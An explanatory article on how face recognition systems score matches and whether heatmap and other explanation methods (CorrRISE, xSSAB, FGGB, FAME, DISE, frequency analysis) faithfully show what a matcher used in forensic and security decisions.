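# Can explanations of face recognition and other biometric models be trusted in forensic and security decisions?

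## How does a face recognition system decide, and what would explain its decision?

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to establish whether they show the same person. Like fingerprint and iris recognition, it is a form of biometrics, the recognition of people by bodily or behavioural traits. Phones use it to unlock, airports use it to check travellers' identities, and police forces use it to identify people in photographs and video stills. Systems in the 1960s needed a person to mark the landmarks of each face by hand. Since the 2010s, neural networks have learned the task from millions of labelled photographs, and errors have become rare under good conditions. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) cites a test on visa and border photographs in which the best systems missed the right person in 0.13% of searches through a gallery of 12.4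 million.

That accuracy made the systems' decisions harder to interpret. Early systems measured things a person could name, such as the distance between two landmarks. A modern network combines everything visible in the face, including scars, age and expression, into one list of numbers, which Kim and colleagues call highly discriminative but opaque. When such a system contributes to an arrest or a conviction, the people affected will want to know why it declared a match, and researchers have built several kinds of tools that offer explanations. Whether to believe those explanations depends on what the system computed, so it helps to start with a single comparison.

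### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a shop camera has caught a thief's face and an investigator wants to compare the still with a custody photograph. The still, which shows the unknown person, is called the probe, and the face recognition model that compares the two images is called the matcher. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) described a matcher that became a standard design, and its steps are typical. Software first locates five points on each face and uses them to cut out an aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels, so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly the same place in every crop. The network then turns each crop into a list of 512 numbers called a template, or an embedding in many papers. The last step scales every template to the same length, so that only its direction counts.

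The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two templates. If the templates are a and b, each of length one, then

score = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The system compares the score with a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. If the threshold is 0.40 and the thief's still scores 0.46 against the custody photograph, the system declares a match. Nothing else enters into it.

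The 512 numbers are hard to read because of how the network is trained. During training, the network has an extra layer that holds one direction for each person in the training set (85,000 people in the largest public set that Deng and colleagues prepared). Training turns each image's template towards its own person's direction and away from everyone else's, and a penalty added to the angle forces a closer fit than is needed to separate people. The angle between a template and its own person's direction started at around 90 degrees and ended at around 30. The developers then discarded the extra layer and kept the rest of the network. Nothing in this training defines facial features such as the nose, so none of the numbers in the template has to correspond to one.

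A cosine score of 0.46 also has no fixed meaning, and it is not a 46% chance that the images show the same person. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) points out that this type of training makes correct matches closer than incorrect ones but is not based on any assumption about absolute distances.

Printing the 512 products in the sum above would explain the last step of any match completely and exactly, but the explanation would be of no use to anyone. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) separates the two properties involved. An explanation is "meaningful" if its intended readers understand it, and it has "explanation accuracy" if it correctly reflects how the system produced its output. Most of the difficulty in this field is in achieving both at once.

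### Thresholds, verification and search

A matcher can make two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of non-mate comparisons, those between images of different people, that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of mate comparisons, those between images of the same person, that it wrongly rejects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests matchers from many developers, counts a false match whenever a non-mate's score equals or exceeds the threshold. Raising the threshold far enough brings the FMR down to zero and the FNMR up to one. An error rate therefore applies to a particular threshold and a particular set of images, and a rate quoted by a vendor means little unless both are specified.

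The harm an error does depends on how an agency uses the matcher. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares their live face with the photograph on file for that identity. The result often takes effect immediately, by unlocking a phone or opening a border gate, and an officer steps in mainly when the gate stays closed. In a one-to-many search, there is no claimed identity to check, so the system compares the probe with a gallery of known people. It returns the highest-scoring gallery images as a candidate list for a person to review.

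The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), written for the British Home Office, describes who judges the candidates that a search returns. In retrospective searches, which start from an image of a past event, more than one officer typically judges them. The evaluation assumed a list of up to 200 candidates, though working lists may be shorter. When an officer photographs somebody in the street and searches on the spot, that same officer judges up to six candidates. If a case reaches court, a trained forensic examiner may compare the images afresh.

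Here, agencies can switch off the threshold. NIST (2019) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and a search with one "identification". An investigative search returns a list of candidates however weak their scores are, so someone always ranks first, even if the police have never photographed the thief. NIST also found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

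The National Physical Laboratory measured how the Idemia matcher's errors change with the threshold. The matcher reports scores on its own scale, in the thousands. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981, it made no errors against a gallery of about 180,000 images. All 3,513 searches for people in the gallery ranked the right image first, and no search for an absent person returned anyone. Lowering the threshold to 2010 caused 5% of searches for absent people to return someone, while raising it to 7727 caused 5% of searches for people in the gallery to miss them. At that higher threshold, the matcher found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The probe images were mostly sharp, well-posed pictures of hired extras and volunteer cadets. Operational images vary more, and the laboratory notes that agencies may have to tune the threshold to them.

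Large galleries also make small error rates add up. Take a gallery of one million people, none of whom is the person in the probe, and a threshold at which the FMR is one in a million. The expected number of false matches is one million times one in a million, which is one. The chance of at least one false match follows from a formula in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, which treats the search as N independent comparisons:

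1 − (1 − FMR)^N = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

So with a matcher that errs once in a million comparisons, about 63% of such searches would return an innocent person. This figure assumes that errors are independent, which may not hold. If a few probes resemble many people and most resemble almost no one, the false matches are concentrated in fewer searches, and 63% is too high even though the average is still one false match per search. NIST adds that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons. Some adjust their scores so that false positives stay constant as the gallery grows, and for those, only a trial with real searches can measure how often they return an innocent person.

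### What a match is worth as evidence

Courts need something other than a yes or no that depends on a chosen threshold. According to the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, forensic facial comparison is moving from conclusions such as "it is a match" to the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the evidence if the two images show the same person, divided by its probability if they show different people. A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is a thousand times more probable if the images show the same person.

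It does not mean that the odds are a thousand to one that the suspect is the thief. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* gives the rule that connects the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the investigator found the suspect by searching the million-person gallery and has no other reason to suspect him, the odds that he is the thief were about one in a million before the comparison. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to about one in a thousand. Despite this strong evidence, he is still almost certainly the wrong man, because up to a thousand people in the gallery would match as well as he does. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* does the same calculation for a ballistics database, where a ratio of 10,000 and a list of 100,000 equally likely guns give odds of one in ten.

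*Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that the likelihood ratios observed in facial identification are modest compared with the verbal scales organisations use to express them, so a ratio of 1,000 is not an unrealistically weak example. It also cites guidance from the UK's Forensic Science Regulator that uses the words "much more probable" for ratios between 100 and 1,000. A juror who hears those words about a suspect found by a database search could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

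An analyst can convert a match score into a likelihood ratio through calibration, which involves collecting scores from many pairs of images known to show the same person or different people and fitting a function from score to ratio. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) explains that a ratio computed from the full measurements weighs how similar two items are against how typical the crime-scene item is of the wider population. A ratio computed from the score leaves out typicality, because the score only compares the two items. Vergeer's own experiments concern glass fragments, but he lists face comparison among the fields that use score-based systems, and the same limitation applies there. Two pairs of faces with the same score get the same ratio, even if the faces in one pair are very ordinary and those in the other are very unusual. A picture of the regions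 where two faces agree also leaves out typicality, since it does not show how many other people would agree in those regions.

### Four questions about a match

"Why did the system match these two faces?" can be a request for quite different things:

- Which regions of the images moved the score?
- Which internal features of the network carried it?
- Why did this candidate outrank the next one?
- Is the match correct?

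Researchers most often ask which regions of the face affected the decision. For verification, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, say that after a match, an explanation should show which regions the model treated as similar, and after a non-match, which it treated as dissimilar. The usual tool is a heatmap, which marks the parts of the face said to have mattered. Other methods analyze the network's internal features, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a template as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Explanations can also be written in sentences. In *VerLM*, Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues (2026) built one model that both compares the faces and writes its rationale, whereas *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) used general-purpose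 language models to explain the results of a separate matcher, AdaFace.

An explanation that only identifies regions leaves much unexplained. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Neto, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022), which reviews 81 papers on biometrics, distinguishes the questions "How?", "Why?" and "Where?". Someone who fully understands how a model works can deduce why it gave a particular output, but the reason for one output does not reveal how the model works.

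Explaining a ranking is a separate problem. For searches, Lu and colleagues ask for a heatmap for each of the top candidates, five in their demonstrations, showing where that candidate resembles the probe. This answers the question about regions separately for each candidate. If the thief and the first two candidates all have heavy eyebrows, both candidates' maps may highlight the eyebrows, and a reviewer still cannot tell why one man ranked first. An explanation of the ranking would have to account for the difference between the two scores.

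A description of how a matcher computed its score cannot establish whether the match is correct. Phillips and colleagues explicitly distinguish whether an explanation accurately describes how a system reached its conclusion from whether that conclusion is right. If two unrelated men look alike around the eyes and nose, the matcher may score them above the threshold because of that resemblance. A heatmap that marks the eyes and nose would then explain the score accurately, but the police would have the wrong man, and nothing in the heatmap would indicate the error.

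### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define the terms used in most of this debate. They wrote about language software, but the definitions apply directly to face recognition. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether it is faithful or the model was correct.

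Facial hair can affect how similar a face recognition system rates photographs of two different men. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) found that pairs of different men scored higher, on average, when both had facial hair than when only one did. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) found that scores fell as the difference in facial hair grew. At a single threshold, the false match rate among African-American men was nearly 10 times as high for the worst combination of facial hairstyles as for the best, and among Caucasian men it was 25 times as high.

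Suppose two different men with similar full beards get a score just above the threshold, and would have scored below it without the beards. A heatmap that marks the beards explains the match correctly, even though it looks like a malfunction. It would warn a reviewer that the match depends on facial hair, which either man could shave off. A heatmap that marks the eyes and the bridge of the nose looks more like the work of a careful examiner, but it gives the wrong reason for the match.

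Most reviewers would probably prefer the first map, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject having people rate explanations for faithfulness, because people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful. If they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmaps highlight random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions whose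 maps highlighted words, and would make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, since an explanation simplifies and must lose something. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose judging how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Testing this requires an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For the two bearded men, that could mean covering the beard in one image, computing the score again, and then doing the same with the eyes.

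## How is a heatmap of a face match made?

Many methods make a heatmap by covering one part of the face at a time, such as the beard, computing the match score again, and colouring that part by how much the score changed. Others leave the image as it is and use the network's internal calculations to find which pixels the score is most sensitive to. Both approaches began with image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed classes such as "elephant", and both needed changes before they could explain a face match.

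### From one image to two

A classifier's heatmap explains one output for one picture. For example, the method RISE hides random parts of a picture and finds which parts, when visible, tend to give a high probability of "elephant". A face matcher has no class for the person in a photo. It only gives a score for a pair of images, so a heatmap has to explain that score.

Replacing the class probability with the score is easy, but the second image is harder to handle. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, point out that the most important regions of a single face may not be the regions it shares with another face. If the thief has a very unusual nose and the man in the custody photograph has an ordinary one, the nose is the thief's most distinctive feature and also the best evidence against the match. The heatmap of the still therefore has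 to change with the photograph it is compared with. It also has to show dissimilar regions as well as similar ones, whereas a heatmap for "elephant" only needs to show the evidence for an elephant.

Grad-CAM, a popular method for explaining classifiers, can also highlight the wrong part of a face. It rates the cells of the network's last feature grid, which may have only 7 by 7 cells, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. On a 112 by 112 crop, each cell then colours a block of 16 by 16 pixels, which makes sense only if the cell responds to those pixels. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) traced individual cells back to the pixels that influenced them. In the deeper face networks, cells at the top of the grid drew on the centre of the face. An enlarged map could therefore colour the forehead because of information from the nose.

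### Covering parts of the face

The simplest methods use only the matcher's scores. In *On Black-Box Explanation for Face Verification*, Mery and Morris started with two photographs of the gymnast Simone Biles, which ArcFace scored at 0.5699. Removing one eye from the probe lowered the score to 0.4226, a drop of 0.1473. Removing one ear instead lowered it to 0.5643, a drop of 0.0056. By this measure, the eye mattered about 26 times as much as the ear.

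Their "single removal" map repeats the test at every point of a grid. Call the reference photograph A and the probe B, and let B(i, j) be the probe with a soft-edged round spot blacked out at row i and column j. The value of the map at that point is

H(i, j) = score(A, B) − score(A, B(i, j))

The method then blurs the values to fill the gaps between grid points and rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Because of this rescaling, the most important spot is always bright red, whether hiding it lowered the match score by 0.15 or 0.005. A region that raises the score when hidden appears at the blue end of the scale, so a reader will think it doesn't matter.

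Unlike removal, "single aggregation" starts from a black image, uncovers one spot of the probe at a time and records how far the score rises. The two methods can produce different maps. Suppose that either eyebrow alone is enough to raise the score. The aggregation map then shows both eyebrows, but the removal map shows neither, because hiding one changes the score little while the other is still visible.

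Mery and Morris also made "greedy" versions of the two maps. These permanently black out (or uncover) the most influential spot, search the changed image for the next one, and stop when the score hardly changes or after a set number of rounds. On the Biles photographs, greedy removal stopped after eight rounds and greedy aggregation after three. A fifth map alternates between adding and removing spots until it finds a reduced image that scores about the same as the whole face. Mery and Morris prefer the sixth map, an average of the first four, because it stayed stable and centred on the parts of the face they considered relevant, though the second reason concerns only the map's plausibility.

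Single spots also reveal little about how regions work together. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to face pairs under the name S-RISE. Each of its 1,000 random masks leaves several soft-edged spots of one image visible. The method scores every masked image against the untouched other image and adds up the masks, each multiplied by its score:

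H = s₁M₁ + s₂M₂ + … + s₁₀₀₀M₁₀₀₀

A region gets a high total if it tends to be visible when the match score is high. S-RISE makes one such map for the probe with a mate and another for the probe with a non-mate, then re-weights them by the difference between the two match scores. This makes the map for the higher-scoring pair brighter, but it does not show which regions made that pair's score higher than the other's.

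### CorrRISE and a face with two regions

CorrRISE, which Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi introduced in their 2023 paper, replaces the weighted sum with a correlation. It works in five steps:

1. Generate a large number of random masks, each with ten square patches of 30 by 30 pixels.
2. Apply each mask to the first image and score the result against the untouched second image.
3. For every pixel, calculate the correlation between its visibility and the score across all the masks.
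4. Mark pixels with a positive correlation as similar and pixels with a negative one as dissimilar.
5. Repeat the process with the second image masked and the first untouched.

The correlation is Pearson's, the standard measure of how closely two quantities rise and fall together, which runs from −1 to 1. If s_k is the score with mask k, M_k(i, j) is the visibility of the pixel under that mask (1 for visible, 0 for hidden), and a bar marks an average over all masks, then

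r(i, j) = Σ (s_k − s̄)(M_k(i, j) − M̄(i, j)) / √[Σ (s_k − s̄)² × Σ (M_k(i, j) − M̄(i, j))²]

Imagine a face with only two regions, the eyes and the mouth, and four masks that cover every combination:

| Eyes | Mouth | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.10 |
| visible | hidden | 0.50 |
| hidden | visible | 0.20 |
| visible | visible | 0.70 |

The score averages 0.60 when the eyes are visible and 0.15 when they are not, a difference of 0.45. For the mouth, the averages are 0.45 and 0.30, a difference of 0.15. Because each region is visible in exactly half of the trials, its correlation with the score is half the difference divided by the standard deviation of the four scores (about 0.238). This is about 0.94 for the eyes and 0.31 for the mouth, so the map would show bright eyes and a much fainter mouth.

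S-RISE's weighted sum would rank the eyes and mouth in the same order, but it doesn't give irrelevant regions a value of zero. If we add a patch of background that has no effect on the score and run all eight combinations, the totals are 2.4 for the eyes, 1.8 for the mouth and 1.5 for the background. The background gets 1.5 only because it is visible in half the combinations. Its correlation is exactly zero. A region that lowers the score when visible, such as a hat that appears in only one photograph, has a negative correlation, so CorrRISE can distinguish dissimilar regions from irrelevant ones.

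The correlation also doesn't show how regions interact or how much they change the score. The mouth adds 0.10 to the score when the eyes are hidden and 0.20 when they are visible, but a single value for the mouth cannot show this difference. If the four scores were 0.40, 0.44, 0.41 and 0.46, the correlations would still be 0.94 and 0.31, even though hiding the whole face would lower the score by only 0.06. A bright region on a CorrRISE map is one whose visibility tracks the score closely, but it may change the score very little.

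CorrRISE masks one image at a time because a matcher can mistake two unrelated faces for the same person when the same mask covers both. The first version used 500 masks and dimmed each patch by a random amount. For the extended 2024 version, Lu and colleagues used 1,000 masks and made the patches black, because random, interpolated and Gaussian values worked less well in their tests. Ten patches contain 9,000 pixels, or 72% of the crop, though they cover less than that when they overlap. CorrRISE therefore builds its map from scores for heavily covered faces, whereas the matcher made its original decision on the unmasked images.

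*XAIface*, by Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues, describes a toolkit that offers CorrRISE and a related method, FV-RISE, which masks only the probe. Instead of correlating the masks, FV-RISE splits them into two groups by comparing their scores with the score of the uncovered pair. A weighted sum of one group gives a similarity map, a weighted sum of the other gives a dissimilarity map, and the user sees the map that fits the decision. FV-RISE uses 10,000 masks, each stretched from a grid of only 5 by 5 cells.

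### Tracing the score back to the pixels

A developer with access to the network can make a heatmap from gradients instead of covering parts of the image. The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software can compute it for every pixel at once in a backward pass, the same calculation used to adjust a network during training.

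Gradients can trace the 512 products in the match score back to places on the face. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called xSSAB. The method first divides the decision threshold by the number of products. With a threshold of 0.40, that gives 0.40 / 512, or about 0.00078, which is the value each product would have if all were equal and the score just reached the threshold. Products above this value count as arguments for a match and products below it as arguments against, so a small positive product can count against a match even though it raises the score.

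xSSAB then takes the gradient of each group separately, treating the other image's template as fixed:

map = |∂(sum of products for) / ∂pixel| − |∂(sum of products against) / ∂pixel|

The method averages the absolute gradients over the three colour channels and blurs the result, since the raw map looks fragmented. If an agency lowers its threshold from 0.40 to 0.30, some products switch between counting for and against a match, and the heatmap changes even though the two images still score 0.46. Because the gradients are absolute, a pixel looks the same whether brightening it would strengthen or weaken the arguments for a match. The map shows where changes to the image would affect those arguments, which is not quite the same as where the faces are alike.

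Gradients are also noisy. They can fluctuate sharply over small distances and fade on the way back through the layers, so a template entry that dominates the score may leave hardly any trace in the heatmap. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, deal with this by computing a separate gradient map for each entry. Their method, FGGB, scales all these maps to the same overall size and then combines them. If G_k is the scaled map for entry k, a_k and b_k are the two templates' values there, t is the threshold and N is the number of entries, the heatmap is

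S = Σ G_k × (a_k b_k − t/N)

Its positive parts form the similarity map and its negative parts the dissimilarity map. Over all 512 entries, the weights in brackets add up to the score minus the threshold. For the thief's still, that is 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06, the margin by which the pair matched. The finished heatmap is less exact, because the scaling gives an entry that barely responds to the pixels as much overall weight as one that responds strongly. The threshold is a parameter, although Lu and colleagues describe FGGB as parameter-free. Zhang and Günther remark that the FGGB paper does not explain how to choose the threshold.

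Zhang and Günther's own method, FAME, does without a threshold. An ordinary gradient describes only a tiny change to the image, so FAME makes many such changes in succession. It grew out of an adversarial attack, a way of altering an image to fool a network. To find similar regions, it changes one image step by step so that the match score s falls, while the other image's template stays fixed. To find dissimilar regions, it makes 1 − s fall, which pushes the score up. Each step is

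new image = old image − η × gradient / (largest absolute gradient)

where the gradient is that of s or of 1 − s, and η is 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. After 500 steps, FAME takes the absolute difference between the altered image and the original, converts it to greyscale and blurs it. Pixels that changed a lot are the ones it marks as important.

The dissimilarity map uses the gradient of 1 − s, which is the gradient of s with its sign reversed. The first step therefore changes every pixel by the same amount as it does for the similarity map, but in the opposite direction. FAME then discards the direction, so the two maps can differ only because the later steps take the image along different paths. Zhang and Günther also have doubts about dissimilar regions, since it is hard to say which parts of two different people's faces should be the most dissimilar, and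 they concentrate on the similarity maps.

### Why this candidate and not another?

All of these methods can explain a single pair, but the maps for many pairs look much the same. *Explainable Face Recognition*, by Williford, May and Byrne, cites earlier work in which the area around the eyes and nose dominated the similarity between faces. When that happens, as with the heavy eyebrows, separate maps cannot explain why one candidate ranks above another. The paper therefore compares three images at once: the probe, a mate (another image of the same person) and a non-mate (an image of someone else). In casework, where nobody yet knows who the person in the probe is, the leading candidate would serve as the mate and one of the other candidates as the non-mate.

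The two-region face shows why this matters. Suppose that a second candidate has very similar eyes but a different mouth:

| Visible in the probe | Score, first candidate | Score, second candidate | Lead of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| eyes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| mouth | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| both | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If we correlate each region's visibility with the first candidate's lead over the second, instead of with his score, we get about 0.30 for the eyes and 0.90 for the mouth. The mouth therefore explains most of why he beat the second candidate, even though the eyes explain why he scored highly.

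Williford and colleagues express the lead through the triplet loss, a quantity that developers also use to train face networks. With templates p for the probe, m for the mate and n for the non-mate,

L = max(0, ‖p − m‖² − ‖p − n‖² + α)

where ‖p − m‖ is the distance between two templates and α is a margin. For templates of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the match score, so the loss becomes max(0, α − 2 × lead). It is small when the mate is well ahead. If the lead exceeds half of α, the loss is zero and so is its gradient, which leaves nothing to trace back. The margin therefore has to be large enough for the pair of candidates in question.

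Several of the tested methods build on excitation backpropagation (EBP). EBP starts with a unit of probability at one node of the network and passes it down layer by layer, dividing it among the nodes below in proportion to how active they are and how strongly they excite the node above. The probability that reaches the image forms the heatmap. A contrastive version discards the activity that two identities have in common. Because the contrastive maps were noisy, a truncated version keeps them only where the ordinary EBP map is strong.

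Subtree EBP, one of two new methods in the paper, chooses its starting points inside the network. It calculates the gradient of the triplet loss at every node and selects the nodes that contribute most to moving the probe towards the mate and away from the non-mate. It then runs EBP down from each selected node and averages the maps, giving more weight to those from nodes with larger gradients. In the paper's illustration, which uses 27 nodes, those close to the image produce small, precise spots, while those close to the template highlight the whole nose and both eyes.

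The other new method, DISE, returns to covering parts of the probe. Each mask hides two small areas, which DISE fills with a blurred copy of the image. The mask's weight is the amount by which hiding those areas reduces the mate's lead, or zero if the lead does not shrink. (The paper's two formulas list the mate and non-mate in opposite orders, so anyone who programs DISE should check that the sign matches this description.) To save time, DISE uses an EBP map to concentrate its masks on areas that usually matter, and it places none in the lower-scoring half of the map. This avoids wasting masks on the background, but DISE therefore cannot show when a match depends on the background.

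Lu and Ebrahimi object to explaining three images together. They argue that a face recognition system scores each pair independently, and that the regions where the probe most resembles the mate are not necessarily those where it least resembles the non-mate. This objection is good for a border gate, where there is no second candidate, but weaker for a search. The drawback of a contrastive map is that it explains the result only relative to the chosen non-mate, so replacing the second candidate with the fifth can change the map.

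### Fine detail or broad shading

A heatmap shows where information came from but not what kind it was. A bright cheek could mean that the matcher used its overall shading or that it used the texture of the skin. Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, address this by removing levels of detail instead of regions. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the general shading (low frequencies) to very fine ones that carry edges and texture (high frequencies). The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern:

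F(k, l) = (1/N²) Σ Σ I(x, y) × e^(−2πi(kx + ly)/N)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at column x and row y, N is the width of the square image, and k and l are the numbers of times the pattern repeats across and down. The method sets one band of frequencies to zero in both images, converts them back into ordinary pictures and scores the pair again. It leaves the average brightness alone. The influence of band B is the change in the score:

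h(B) = |score of the original pair − score without band B|

The result is a bar chart with one bar per band, rescaled so that the bars add up to 1. An alternative chart keeps the sign of each change. For example, if the thief's pair scores 0.46 with all the bands and 0.36 without one of them, that band raised the score by 0.10. If removing another band increases the score to 0.48, that band lowered it by 0.02.

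Huber and Damer propose the chart as a supplement to heatmaps. One use they explore is comparing images of different resolution, where they expected low frequencies to matter more because a blurry camera still has little fine detail. Removing the same band from both images ensures that the information is gone, but the two images might become more alike for that reason alone. CorrRISE avoids this kind of shared alteration with its masks.

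### Access, cost and settings

The choice of method often depends on what the matcher's vendor provides. Methods that cover or filter the images need only a way to submit altered images and read the numerical scores, so they also work on commercial software. Gradient and EBP methods need the network's weights. In this table, a run is one pass of one image through the network, and the counts for template entries assume a template with 512 entries.

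| Method | Access | Work required | Settings a user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mery and Morris's maps | scores | one run per grid point, repeated every round in the greedy maps | spot width, grid spacing, stopping rule |
| S-RISE | scores | 2,000 runs per pair | number of masks, number and size of spots |
| CorrRISE | scores | 1,000 runs per pair (2023) or 2,000 (2024) | number of masks; number, size and fill of patches |
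| xSSAB | weights | one forward and one backward pass per image | threshold, blur |
| FGGB | weights | 512 gradient maps per image | threshold |
| Subtree EBP | weights | one gradient calculation, then one EBP pass per selected node | non-mate, margin, number of nodes |
| DISE | weights, for the EBP map | one run per mask | non-mate, margin, size and fill of masks, excluded area |
| FAME | weights | 500 forward and backward passes per map | step size, number of steps, blur |
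| Frequency bands | scores | two runs per band | width of the bands, measure of frequency |

Huber and colleagues timed some of these methods on a workstation with a single graphics card. xFace, which slides patches of several sizes across both images, needed 2,260 runs and about 12 seconds for each pair, whereas xSSAB took 0.24 seconds. At those speeds, a list of 200 candidates would take about 40 minutes with xFace and 48 seconds with xSSAB, although processing many masked images at once would narrow the gap. Zhang and Günther acknowledge that FAME is relatively slow, but report that fewer, larger steps and early stopping speed it up with little visible effect on the maps.

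Other settings change the heatmap very visibly. When Zhang and Günther varied FAME's blur on one pair of images, a narrow blur gave a speckled map with highlights around the tip of the nose and the mouth, and a wide blur highlighted almost the entire face. They chose a standard deviation of 7.7 as a compromise. Random masks can also make the map vary slightly from one run to the next, as Mery and Morris observed with RISE, so an examiner who wants to reproduce a heatmap has to save the masks as well as the settings.

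## Do heatmaps show what the matcher used?

Different heatmap methods can mark different parts of the same face. For one search, Lu and colleagues compared several heatmaps of the top candidate. CorrRISE and xFace marked the nose and beard, FGGB concentrated on the nose, and xSSAB concentrated on the eyebrows. They concede that it is hard to tell by looking which map is most accurate.

A heatmap can be tested only with a pair of faces that has a known answer or with an experiment that checks a prediction, and both kinds of test exist for faces. On average, the best heatmaps find regions that affect the match score and clearly outperform random heatmaps. But the ranking of the methods changes from test to test, and the main benchmarks contain hardly any real false matches, where a wrong explanation could do the most harm.

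### The inpainting game

In 2020, Williford and colleagues built a benchmark with known answers, called the inpainting game. Inpainting means using software to fill in a missing part of a picture. If the software repaints only a man's nose, only the nose can distinguish the new face from the old one, so a good heatmap should mark it.

They took 561 photographs of 95 people from a public dataset and fitted a 3D model to each face to locate eight regions: the cheeks and jaw, the mouth, the nose, the left eye, the right eye, the eyebrows, and the left and right sides of the face. They repainted each region separately in every photograph, producing 4,488 altered faces. They then used these to assemble 3,648 triplets, each with a probe, a mate and a "doppelganger", a photograph of the mate with one region repainted, which serves as the non-mate.

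The heatmap method receives these three images and has to mark the parts of the probe that favour the mate over the doppelganger. The experimenters hold back a fourth image, the probe with the same region repainted. They then score the heatmap as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off and treat every pixel brighter than that as marked.
2. Replace the marked pixels in the probe with the corresponding pixels from the repainted probe.
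3. Check whether the matcher now identifies the blended face as the doppelganger instead of the mate.
4. Count marked pixels outside the repainted region as false alarms.
5. Repeat with other cut-offs.

The two versions of the probe are identical outside the repainted region, so swapping pixels there changes nothing. A heatmap that marked the entire face would therefore flip the identity every time. To penalize such heatmaps, the test also measures the false alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered pixels that the heatmap wrongly marks. This rate is unrelated to the matcher's false match rate.

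Most of the repainted faces were too similar to the originals, so Williford and colleagues kept a triplet only if the matcher could distinguish the two identities. The original probe had to score higher with the mate than with the doppelganger, and high enough to pass a threshold set for one false match in 10,000. The repainted probe had to score higher with the doppelganger than with the mate, and pass the same threshold. For the ResNet-101 matcher, this left 543 triplets (15% of the total) from 84 people. The table shows how often each method flipped the identity.

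| Method | Flipped at a 1% false alarm rate | Flipped at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8% | 81.6% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 79.2% |
| Truncated contrastive EBP | 16.7% | 58.2% |
| EBP | 14.3% | 62.6% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2% | 45.4% |

At the stricter setting, even the best method failed on more than half of the triplets. The eyebrow results explain part of the gap between the top two methods. Subtree EBP flipped only 6.5% of the eyebrow triplets at a 1% false alarm rate but 94.2% at 5%, whereas DISE flipped 72.3% at 1%. Williford and colleagues attribute this to subtree EBP being unable to locate regions more precisely than the network represents them, and this network does not represent the eyebrows separately from the eyes. DISE avoids the problem because it covers parts of the image directly. When a subtree EBP map highlights the eyes, the network may therefore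 have used the eyebrows instead.

DISE did not lead with every matcher, though. With LightCNN, a shallower matcher, subtree EBP flipped 25.0% at the stricter setting, compared with 20.2% for DISE. DISE also had a small advantage because Williford and colleagues filled its masks with a blurred image after finding that this scored better in the game than grey.

The filter is reasonable, since no heatmap can explain a distinction that the matcher doesn't make. But it removes every triplet in which the matcher ranks the wrong face first, and those are the errors that a reviewer most needs to understand. The game also restricts each difference to one region, although Williford and colleagues themselves write that lookalikes rarely differ in just one compact feature. A search through a million faces tends to return people who differ slightly from the thief across the whole face, and a good score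 in the game is weak evidence that a heatmap of such a pair shows what the matcher used.

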